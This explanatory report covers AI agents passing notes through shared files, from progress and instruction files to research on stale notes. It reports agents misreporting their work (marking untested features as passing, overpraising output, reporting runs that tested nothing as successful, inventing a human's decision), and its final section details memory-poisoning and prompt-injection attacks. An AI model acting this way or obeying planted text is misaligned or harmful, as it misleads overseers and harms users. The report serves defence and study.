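# AI agents that leave notes for later agents in shared files: cases, risks and rules

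## How an agent can leave something for a later agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. A run is one agent's work on one task, within a fixed budget of computation. When the run ends, the agent loses its working memory, but the files it wrote may remain. Some of those files are in shared storage, meaning any folder, code repository, package store or wiki that more than one agent can read and write. A note is text or data that one agent leaves there and another can later read. A successor is an agent that continues an earlier agent's work or uses information from it.

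In many software projects, developers rely on each coding agent to write a progress file for the next. Agents have also left notes where no developer had set up a way to do so. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

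### What disappears and what stays

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces in response to other text. An instance is one running copy of the model. A company can run many instances at once from the same weights, so they share what the model learned in training but not what happens to each of them afterwards.

Besides its weights, an instance has only its context window to work from, which holds the task, the output of its tools and its own earlier steps. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The largest windows of current Claude models hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

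By default, an agent carries nothing over from one session to the next. Pocock explains in *Stateless* that the model keeps nothing between requests, so the software around it has to send the whole context again each time. Within a run, this context grows and the agent appears to remember, but a new session starts without it. The run doesn't change the model's weights either. If a user corrected the agent on Monday, the correction existed only as text in that session's context window.

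Information can persist in three places: the context, storage outside the model, and the weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of agent memory, divides the field the same way.

An agent's context lasts as long as its run. When the context window is nearly full, software can keep the run going through compaction. The model summarises the conversation so far, and the summary replaces the original text, with some loss of detail. Compaction is easy to confuse with writing to other agents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls suspecting that early reports of OpenAI's agents "leaving notes" were a garbled reference to compaction summaries, but the transcripts showed separate agents messaging one another.

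Storage outside the model lasts until someone deletes it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a typical arrangement, in which the model asks to create, read, edit or delete files in one directory and the customer's software carries out the request. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes the advantages of such a memory over learning stored in one model's weights, which are that people can inspect it, edit it and move it from one agent to another. A file influences an agent only once its text enters that agent's context.

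Information stored in a model's weights reaches the most agents, since every instance shares them, but weights are a poor place to keep a particular fact. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) says such a fact is hard to locate, delete or update, and gives this as the reason most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect. An ordinary agent cannot write to its own weights, though this reflects current practice more than a fixed limit. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares agents that adapt after deployment through their context, through weight updates, or through both. Developers can also train a new model on text that older agents produced, which is a slower way for the content of a note to outlast its file.

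### Who picks it up

"A later agent" can mean four different things, and a note that serves one of them well may be useless or harmful to another.

- It can be a fresh run on the same task. Keeping track of a project across several sessions is one of the uses that Anthropic lists for its memory tool. The tool adds an instruction that the context window "might be reset at any moment", and that the model should check the directory before doing anything else. The successor has the same goal as the writer, so even a terse note tends to make sense.
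- It can be another instance on the same task, perhaps at the same moment. Here a note can carry a finished answer straight across. That saves effort in ordinary work. In a test it spoils the measurement, because the developer wanted to know what each instance could do alone. Some of OpenAI's agents with identical tasks formed teams, as Wijk and colleagues found.
- It can be an instance on a different task. Only the general part of the note is of use to it: a fact about the software, a warning, a trick that works everywhere. Companies now sell this as a feature. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes an assistant whose memory from a team's public channels is available across the whole workspace, while each private channel keeps its own store.
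- It can be a newer model, with different weights but access to the same files. Anthropic's memory tool works with all Claude models from Claude 4 on, and the files live in the customer's application, so a replacement model can open a directory that its predecessor filled.

The writer often cannot choose among these readers. Anyone with permission to read a shared folder can read a file in it for as long as the file exists.

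### Five steps, and what goes wrong at each

A note has an effect only if an agent writes it, the storage keeps it, and another agent finds it, interprets it, and then acts on it or rewrites it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Tampere University in Finland that shows these steps separately. Each of four agents in a group received a short arithmetic problem and access to a store for named values. The instructions described the store as a private scratch space and did not mention other agents, but all four agents shared it.

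Two of the four agents each held half of one calculation. In one group, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Each had to report the product of the two sums, 1326, without seeing the other's number. The other two agents had problems they could solve alone. The researchers ran nine models, usually with 50 groups per condition, and a colleague rebuilt the whole environment from a written protocol to check whether the results held up.

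The models first differed in how often they saved intermediate results. Some never saved one and others saved one in every group, and a model's place in its vendor's range did not predict which it would do. An agent can also write too much, or write something false. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, warns that a fact the model invented can become a persistent false belief once it is stored.

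The note can then be lost in storage. In the group above, both agents with self-contained problems saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so the second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. Deliberate deletion and access rules also keep notes from later agents. When Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a truly private store and changed nothing else, the number of groups in which both partners answered correctly fell from 49 of 50 to none, and in the rebuilt environment from 47 to none.

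Whether an agent found another agent's entry depended mainly on whether it looked in the store after the entry was written. The standard instructions told agents to check the workspace again before submitting an answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 groups with that sentence and in 1 of 50 without it, and the figures were the same in the rebuilt environment. Without the sentence, agents still looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, but did not look again after their partners had written. Across all models and both environments, agents read an unexplained entry in 493 of the 501 groups where one was visible when they looked.

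Entries didn't name their author, which made them harder to interpret. The agent whose 52 had vanished read back 77, judged that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted 52. Its answer was right, so rejecting 77 did no harm. But 77 was the correct answer to another agent's problem, as the author's name would have shown. The reverse error, in which an agent retrieves stale or irrelevant information and treats it as if it still applied, is more dangerous. Han and colleagues list it among the typical failures of memory systems.

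The last step is the hardest to observe, because a log of who opened a file does not show what the reader did with it. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore also looked at outcomes. In 1,214 valid groups in the main study, no agent read another's entry. Of these groups, none that started with an empty store had both partners find the answer. So the entries helped the paired agents find it.

A reader may also correct the note, delete it or write a new version, and then the five steps begin again with a new author. Repeating the steps can improve a note, but it can also entrench a mistake. Han and colleagues describe how a procedure that succeeded for the wrong reason may become a reusable skill, which the agent then repeats.

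### One note and a hundred attempts

A single note can matter a lot. Suppose 100 agents work on similar tasks, and each has a 2% chance of discovering a trick that makes the task easy. If they work in isolation, about two of them will find it (100 × 0.02 = 2).

Now ask how likely it is that at least one agent discovers it. Each agent fails with probability 0.98, so all 100 fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore

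1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

If an agent that finds a trick leaves a readable note, every later agent that reads the note learns the trick. A discovery that would otherwise have stayed with two agents in a hundred then has an 87% probability of becoming available to any number of later agents.

The number of the original hundred agents that benefit depends on timing. If they start one after another, and each reads the notes before trying, agent number *k* ends up with the trick with probability 1 − 0.98^*k*. On average, about 57 of the hundred end up with it, compared with two without notes. The chance that an agent has discovered the trick passes one half at the 35th agent, and every agent that starts after the discovery learns it from the notes.

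The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the note is true, and that later agents find it and believe it. Independence is the weakest assumption for copies of one model, because they share weights and tend to try the same things. If one misses the trick, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, all hundred succeed or fail together. The average number that find the trick in isolation is still two, but the chance that at least one agent finds it drops from 87% to 2%. Different tasks, different models and some randomness in how a model picks its words raise that chance.

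Suppose that only half of the later agents find the note and believe it, while the rest try for themselves. The expected number of agents with the trick is then about 30 of the hundred, still fifteen times the number if the agents were isolated. If 2% of agents instead reach a plausible but wrong conclusion and write it down, the error spreads to later agents just as efficiently.

One agent can find the trick in this example alone, but in the Tampere experiment no one could find the answer alone, however many times they tried, because each partner had only half of the input. Notes can therefore combine partial results as well as spread complete ones. Wijk and colleagues judged that OpenAI's agents together reached some milestones that even a long-lived single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached.

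### Blackboards and insect trails

Computer scientists built systems on shared notes long before language models. Carnegie Mellon University developed Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program, from 1971 to 1976. It combined many specialised but unreliable components, including some that analysed sounds, some that predicted syntax and some that rated meaning. tianpan.co's *The Blackboard Is Back* (2026) describes how the components posted partial guesses to a shared workspace, the blackboard, and built on one another's. A scheduler decided at every step which contribution to carry out next. In the 1980s David Gelernter's Linda generalised the shared workspace into a "tuple space", a common memory through which independent programs could exchange data.

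The other idea, stigmergy, comes from biology. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 for the way termites coordinate their building. The traces that one termite's work leaves in its surroundings prompt the next termite's work, without any termite directing the others. Similarly, ants returning from food lay a scent trail that other ants follow and strengthen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as the equivalents of the trail for language-model agents.

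Blackboards and stigmergic media differ in control. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, a study of agents that wrote to a public wiki, argues that the wiki was a stigmergic medium rather than a blackboard because it had no component that decided who should act next. The difference matters when two agents write at once. *CodeCRDT* (2025) notes that blackboard systems put all writes through one central queue and Linda used locks, while stigmergy offers only best effort. With best effort, a write can be lost, as the "eighth_term" answer was.

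Much current practice falls between the two. In *An Accidental Blackboard*, Edwards-Alexander (2026) describes how ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks spent four days building an airline disruption system with coding agents. To catch errors early, they told the agents to keep plans in the shared repository and commit changes continually. As a side effect, the agents could see one another's plans. When one agent marked a line as in progress, the others left it alone until it was finished. Edwards-Alexander calls this a blackboard that lacked some key parts. By Lütje's test it was closer to stigmergy, since no scheduler assigned the lines. The arrangement was also fragile. The frequent commits overloaded the team's automated checks, and once the engineers had the agents share their changes less often, the agents could no longer keep steady track of one another's progress.

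## Handover files in software projects

Coding agents write most of their notes to each other because a developer asked them to. An agent usually needs many runs to build a large program. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each arrives not knowing what happened on the previous one. The post describes a set of files that lets each run continue the work of the last.

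### The first run and the runs after it

Anthropic's example was a clone of claude.ai, its own chat website. A harness (the software that starts the model, gives it tools and restarts it when a run ends) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop. Given only a short request, the agents failed in two ways. Some tried to build the whole app at once and ran out of context partway. The next agent then found a half-built feature with no explanation, and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the app to run again. Later in the project, an agent would see that much of the app already worked and declare the job done. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summaries did not always include clear instructions.

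Anthropic's remedy was to give the first run a different prompt from all the others. The first agent prepares the ground for its successors by writing:

- a feature list in JSON, a structured text format. For the claude.ai clone it had over 200 entries, such as a user opening a new chat, typing a question and seeing a reply. Each entry has a description, the steps for testing it and a "passes" field, which starts as false;
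- a script, init.sh, that starts the app on a local server;
- a progress file, claude-progress.txt, where agents log what they have done;
- a first commit in git, the version-control system that keeps every saved state of the code along with a message about the change.

Every later run follows the same routine:

1. Check the working directory, because the agent may edit only the files inside it.
2. Read the progress file and the recent git history.
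3. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that does not yet pass.
4. Start the app with init.sh and try its basic functions. In the clone, this meant opening a chat, sending a message and waiting for the reply. If something is broken, repair it before adding anything new.
5. Build the chosen feature, and only that one.
6. Test the feature in a browser, as a user would, and only then change "passes" to true.
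7. Commit the code with a descriptive message and add a summary to the progress file.

Some details of the setup are meant to stop agents from damaging the notes. Anthropic chose JSON for the feature list because the model was less likely to improperly rewrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, a looser text format. The prompt allows agents to change only the "passes" field and strongly warns them against deleting or editing tests. If an agent breaks the code, the next one can use git to restore a working version.

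The "passes" field is the weakest part of the handover. Without explicit instructions, Claude would run small tests and even send requests to the server, yet still mark as complete some features that did not work end to end. A wrong "true" does more harm than a missing entry because the next agent chooses only among features marked as not passing. Browser testing caught many of these errors but missed others because the agent could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes. Features that relied on those boxes tended to have more bugs.

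In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported that agents confidently praise their own work even when a human would find it mediocre. The company therefore used separate agents to build and evaluate the work, and had them communicate through files. Before each stage, the builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it, and the evaluator replied in the same file or a new one until they agreed. For the level editor of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. A single agent given the same request produced a game that did not respond to the controls, while the larger system produced a playable one at more than 20 times the cost.

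That comparison rests on one run of each kind, and all of this is a vendor's account of its own product. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary by another software vendor, notes that Anthropic's original post gives no feature completion rates, bug rates or baseline comparison. The routine is sensible, but the post doesn't show how much each file contributes.

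### What a progress file should record

Finished code shows a later agent what worked, but not what earlier agents tried and abandoned. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) therefore ranks failed approaches, with the reasons they failed, as the most important content of a progress file. Without this record, later runs try the same failed approaches again. The guide also suggests recording the current status, completed tasks, known limitations and tables of the program's accuracy at key points.

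The guide's example comes from a program that calculates what the afterglow of the Big Bang should look like. An agent had tried one numerical method for a set of equations, found it unsuitable and switched to another. One line in the file recorded what the agent had tried, why it switched and which method it used instead. Claude Opus 4.6 built the program over a few days, with several restarts, and the program's results came within one percent of an established program's. The guide also suggests a file where human collaborators can leave new instructions, which the harness then inserts into the agent's context during a run.

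Agents also keep notes just for their own later use. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of Anthropic's posts, mentions a Claude agent that played Pokémon and tracked its objectives, the regions it had explored and its combat strategies over thousands of game steps. The notes let it continue after it lost its context.

How much a model needs such notes changes from one generation to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. Compaction did not fix this, so the harness had to clear the context and start a fresh agent, which could continue only if the handover file contained enough information. Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with compaction, but kept the files passed between builder and evaluator.

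### Instruction files

A progress file changes with every run, while an instruction file records what should hold for every run, such as how to build and test the project, where its parts are and which conventions to follow. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md, a format many other tools now use. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites the AGENTS.md project's count of more than 60,000 public repositories containing such a file. The files in the paper's own sample averaged 641 words.

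Developers write many of these instruction files by hand, but Claude Code and Codex each have a command that makes the agent study the repository and write the file itself. A file written this way is a note from one agent to every later one.

Instruction files have an unusually strong influence on a model because of how they reach it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, show that Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a user message, with a preface telling the model that it "MUST follow them exactly as written". The project's code reaches the model only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hostile text in a web page or file cannot redirect an agent, but this ranking also favors an instruction file over the code when the file is outdated.

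### Claiming tasks in a C compiler

Agents that run at the same time can also use files to divide work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes an experiment in which 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler without internet access. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, dates the post to 5 February 2026.

Each agent worked in its own container on its own copy of a shared repository. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, into a folder called current_tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged the other agents' changes into its copy, sent its work to the shared repository and deleted its claim. The harness then started a new session in a fresh container.

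Carlini added no other means of communication and no agent to direct the rest. Most agents took the next obvious problem. They were instructed to keep extensive READMEs and progress files, because each new agent spent a lot of time orienting itself. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents consumed 2 billion input tokens and produced 140 million output tokens. This cost just under $20,000, or roughly $10 a session. The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

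The claim files helped while the project had many separate tasks, but they stopped helping when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, which amounts to one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini then changed the test so that GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel and Claude's compiler handled a random selection of the remaining files. Different agents then met different bugs, so they could divide the work again.

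The finished compiler still needed GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, its own assembler and linker were buggy, and the code it generated ran slowly. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini works for the company that made the model, but anyone can inspect the code, and Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed it and was generally impressed.

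### Plans that became a meeting place

Carlini designed the claim files for coordination, but the plan files in Thoughtworks' airline disruption project came to serve that purpose by accident. The engineers had told their agents to tie each plan to a numbered section of a common specification, which helped because all the plans then referred to the same parts of the system.

One agent was writing a component that checks whether a proposed recovery plan breaks any rules, for example by leaving a flight without a legal crew. Another was writing the search for recovery plans, which depends on that check. Their plan files recorded where the two components had to connect. When the first agent finished a step, the second also got notes on how the first had implemented it.

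Once the engineers noticed this, they began to use it. They told one agent to watch the repository for a cost model that someone else's agent was building, and to integrate the model when it arrived. The agent did so. The agents had therefore coordinated without being asked only at first. Edwards-Alexander traces that early coordination to a single prompt in which the team had asked for something else, and doubts that the team could reliably produce it again. The account is one participant's description of a four-day exercise, with no comparison group that worked without visible plans. Edwards-Alexander has since started building Talwrn, a separate tool for such messages, in the belief that they should not depend on how often agents commit code.

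### Do instruction files help?

Researchers have tested instruction files more carefully than progress files and have found small gains. Gloaguen and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, collected 138 tasks from 12 software projects whose developers had written an instruction file. They ran four coding agents on each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated. They also ran 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established set of real software problems for which only generated files were available.

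*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) made a similar comparison on fewer tasks but repeated each task three times. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed instead of success. It had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten projects, with and without an AGENTS.md file.

| Test | File, compared with none | Success | Cost or effort |
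|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, 300 SWE-bench tasks | written by an agent | down 0.5% on average | cost up 20% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, 138 new tasks | written by an agent | down 2% on average | cost up 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, 138 new tasks | written by developers | up 2.4% on average | cost up by at most 19% |
| Khatri, Claude Code, 15 tasks | the project's own | 53.3% without, 55.6% with | no significant change in tool calls |
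| Khatri, Codex, 17 tasks | the project's own | 58.8% without, 56.9% with | no change in tool calls |
| Lulla and colleagues, Codex, 124 changes | the project's own | not measured | median time down 28.6%, median output down 16.6% |

No difference in success between having a file and not having one is statistically significant. Gloaguen and colleagues did find that files written by developers did significantly better than the other kind. Khatri's study could easily have missed a real effect because, by its own simulation, a test of that size would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

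The agents used the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains the higher cost. Overviews of the project's structure, which most generated files contained, did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

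Khatri examined attempts that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than information. In one, the task required refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Knowing more about the repository would not have corrected that choice.

A file can still save work when it contains a fact that takes a long time to discover. One of Khatri's projects had a full test suite that took more than 20 minutes to run, and its AGENTS.md included a warning about this. With the warning, Claude ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

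It is harder to explain why Lulla and colleagues found savings where Gloaguen and colleagues found extra cost. The choice of agent does not explain the difference, since both teams tested Codex with closely related models. Lulla and colleagues used only small changes, of at most 100 lines, and selected files that covered conventions, architecture and the purpose of the project. The two teams also counted different things. In the study by Lulla and colleagues, the median for output tokens fell, but the median for all tokens rose by about 1%, because most of what an agent processes is input. An agent can therefore finish sooner without costing less. Lulla and colleagues also did not check the results fully, and only inspected a sample of 50 to make sure that the agent had produced a real attempt.

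All three studies used models from 2025 or early 2026 and gave each agent a complete task in a working repository. None required an agent to continue another's unfinished work, which is what a progress file is for. The evidence for progress files therefore still consists mainly of reports from the people who build with them.

### Notes that outlive the code

An instruction that was correct when written can be wrong a month later. Treude and Baltes ran an automatic checker on the instruction files of 356 repositories and found references to code that no longer existed in 23.0% of them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites this result as the closest precedent for its own work. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed after their first commit. Well-kept projects have the problem too. After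 the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a file that agents relied on still listed version 18 for 13 days.

The harm a stale line does depends on whether the agent finds out that it is wrong. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied lines whose errors can be seen in the repository. They took three real examples from active projects: a test command, the location of some code and a procedure for adding a component. Two models fixed 22 bugs with the line left stale, corrected or removed, in 732 runs overall.

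The AGENTS.md file in pyflow, a tool for analysing programs, told agents to run the tests in a folder that the developers had moved in July 2026. The instruction was still there after two later edits of the file, and agents followed it in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents had shortened its output in a way that made the system report success. In 19 of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first checked its repair with a command that ran no tests.

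The agents usually noticed within a few steps and found the right folder, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run with the stale command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. The researchers detected no extra effort in the other cases, and agents never used the stale code location because their tasks did not require it.

The wrong test command wastes only two tool calls, but every later agent that needs the line wastes them again. A thousand such runs would waste about 2,000 calls, while correcting the command takes a one-line edit. No agent in the study made that edit, and several noticed other outdated parts of the file and left those unchanged too. Deleting the line did not fully solve the problem, since Sonnet then needed as many calls to work out how to run the tests as it had wasted on the wrong command.

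A stale convention is more dangerous than a stale path because it produces no error message. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently followed one convention and the instruction file prescribed another. In one, the code recorded messages with a logging tool and the file required plain print statements. Claude Code and Codex each had to add a feature. In 90.1% of their choices, the agents followed the file rather than the surrounding code.

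Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the outdated file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs, but mostly followed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as though the working code were at fault. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

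Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, the rewriting stopped and every test passed. This supports their explanation that agents follow the file because of its rank as an instruction. However, the added sentence assumes that the code is right, as it always was in these projects. A team halfway through replacing an old convention would have a correct instruction file and outdated code, and the same sentence would keep agents on the old convention.

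Some developers check for stale notes automatically. *Codified Context* (2026), a report on one large project, says that outdated documents at least twice led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The project's companion tools include a script that, at the start of a session, compares recent commits with the documentation and warns the agent if the code has changed but the documentation has not.

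### The decision Philip Ward never made

A note can also be wrong from the start without anyone meaning harm. Philip Ward, a software developer, runs a system in which one agent directs several others and all of them save documents to a shared store for later agents. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) recalls watching an agent's reasoning and seeing a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite.

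Ward stopped the agent and asked for the intended approach. The agent was unsure where the supposed decision had come from, but it corrected the document and continued. Ward infers that an earlier agent had invented the decision and saved it, but cites no log showing who wrote the line. Ward says similar things have happened a few times, but does not remember each one exactly.

The explanation is plausible because agents writing about shared work tend to use phrases such as "we decided" or "you approved", even for steps that no human considered. During the run, a reader can check the conversation in the context window to see whether the user approved anything. After the run, only the sentence remains, and a later agent cannot tell it from a real order.

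A human name also makes the error harder to catch. An agent may question a technical claim that doesn't fit the code, but developers train agents to defer to the people they work for. Ward found that agents did not question decisions that carried Ward's name, even clearly bad ones. No experiment has isolated that effect in Ward's system, but Xu and Wu found similar behavior in agents that obeyed an instruction despite seeing the evidence against it. A false attribution can also get someone blamed for an accident they had no part in.

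Ward caught the line only by happening to read along, which the system was meant to make unnecessary. If each entry had shown who wrote it and on whose authority, the later agent would have had something to check.

### Mistakes copied from experience

Some agents store records of whole tasks and consult them when a similar task comes up. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested three such agents, each on a different kind of task, and found that they tend to repeat what the stored record of a similar task shows, which it calls experience-following. This is useful when the record is sound. When the record contains a mistake, the agent repeats it, and if the system also saves the new attempt, the next agent finds two bad examples instead of one. The paper calls this error propagation and distinguishes it from misaligned experience replay, in which the agent reuses a record that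 does not suit the current task.

The researchers compared ways of deciding which records to keep. Adding records selectively and deleting some old ones improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler baseline policies. An agent that keeps every record can therefore perform worse than one with a smaller memory.

Deleting the original bad record may not be enough if agents have already drawn conclusions from it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied systems that store rules, summaries and skills as well as the raw record of what happened. An agent derives a faulty rule from its experience and acts on it, which produces new experience from which it derives the same rule again. The error can therefore persist after agents stop using the note that first contained it.

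Anthropic guarded against a similar chain of errors in its game-making experiment. It instructed the planning agent to describe the product and the broad design but leave out detailed technical choices, because a mistake in those would have passed into everything the other agents built from the plan.

Wang and colleagues go further and store no conclusions. Their design keeps a record of what agents did and how it turned out, and works out guidance from it for each new task. Across several benchmarks, it had the highest overall success rate of the memory designs they compared and made the fewest calls to the model on average. In a system like Ward's, an agent that worked this way would have had to look for the decision in the record of the conversation, which did not contain one.

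## Notes planted by attackers

The false decision in Philip Ward's store was probably an agent's mistake, but an attacker can plant such a line on purpose. In memory poisoning, an outsider gets text into an agent's stored memory or a shared file, and a later run treats it as trustworthy. The attacker usually doesn't need to break into the storage, because an agent that reads the attacker's web page or email may save the text itself.

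### A delayed form of prompt injection

Memory poisoning builds on prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. An ordinary prompt injection has to work during the run in which the agent reads it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference may also forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

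The delay also makes the attack harder to stop and investigate. Microsoft (2026) notes that memory lets an attacker work in stages instead of having to succeed within a single prompt. When the agent takes the harmful action, the text that caused it may not appear in the conversation.

The victim can also be a different user. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA on agents whose users share one memory bank. The attacker has an ordinary account and only asks questions. In the medical version, these questions lead the agent to store records that link one patient's number to another patient's data. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records as examples and looks up the second patient's data instead. Across three kinds of agent, the attackers got their records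 into memory 98.2% of the time on average, and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time.

Later agents trust planted text because it looks like the rest of the file. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are add-on packages that teach an agent new tasks. A malicious skill can write into instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, and the agent cannot tell the skill's lines from the user's. Removing the skill does not remove those lines. A malicious line is likely to influence agents as much as the outdated instructions that Xu and Wu tested.

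### One document and six models

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who controls only one document that the user gives to an assistant, such as a web page, a shared file or a code repository. The attacker cannot read or edit the assistant's memory, does not know its hidden instructions and takes no part in later conversations. The attacker tries to make the assistant save a false statement about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a standing wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain server.

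The attack works only if the assistant stores the statement, retrieves it in a later conversation, and acts on it. To test the first step, the researchers made 700 pairs, each with a realistic document and a false statement. In 500 pairs, the statement was meant to change what the assistant says, and in the other 200 it was meant to change what an agent does with its tools. The attack text followed one template, which an automated search had developed against a different model.

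For the other two steps, the researchers put false statements among ordinary memories and began new conversations without the original document. Half of the new tasks were related to the false statement. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false statements meant to change its answers and 91.5% of those meant to change its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. The rates were lower for all six models when a separate program managed the memory. That program saw only the user's request and the assistant's reply, so a false statement had to appear in the reply before it could be stored.

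The table shows all three steps of the attack for five of the models. It covers statements meant to change the assistant's answers in later conversations on a related subject.

| Model | Assistant stored it | Later conversation retrieved it, if stored | Assistant used it, if retrieved | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
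| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% |

The last column is the product of the other three. For GPT-5.4, this is 0.940 × 0.957 × 0.456 ≈ 0.410. GPT-5.4 stored nearly everything but used less than half of what it retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored false statements least often, but it used the ones in its memory more often than either GPT model did. Storing fewer statements protected Claude much better when they were meant to change an agent's actions. The whole attack worked in 3% of its related tasks, compared with 66% for the most vulnerable model.

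### What lowered the success rate

The subject of the later task made the largest difference. When the task was unrelated to the false statement, the whole attack worked in at most 1% of cases for answers and 5% for actions, mainly because the memory program seldom retrieved the statement. In the agent tasks, a different retrieval method returned the statement every time, and the estimated success rate on unrelated tasks reached 27.5%. Pulipaka and colleagues think related statements are dangerous because they look like useful background. An assistant can follow a false preference while appearing to do what the user asked.

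The software around the model mattered too. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false statement in a setup modelled on OpenAI's product, but fewer in setups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's. The researchers also had five different models manage memory in turn, and the share of false statements that got into memory ranged from 24.3% to 63.8%.

Warnings in the assistant's instructions protected some models much better than others. A simple warning not to save memories from outside documents stopped the attack completely on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 still stored 96.8% of the statements meant to change its answers. A warning that the researchers refined by automated search cut the rate on Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%. When they adapted the attack to that warning, the rate rose to 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored nothing under the refined warning, even against the adapted attack.

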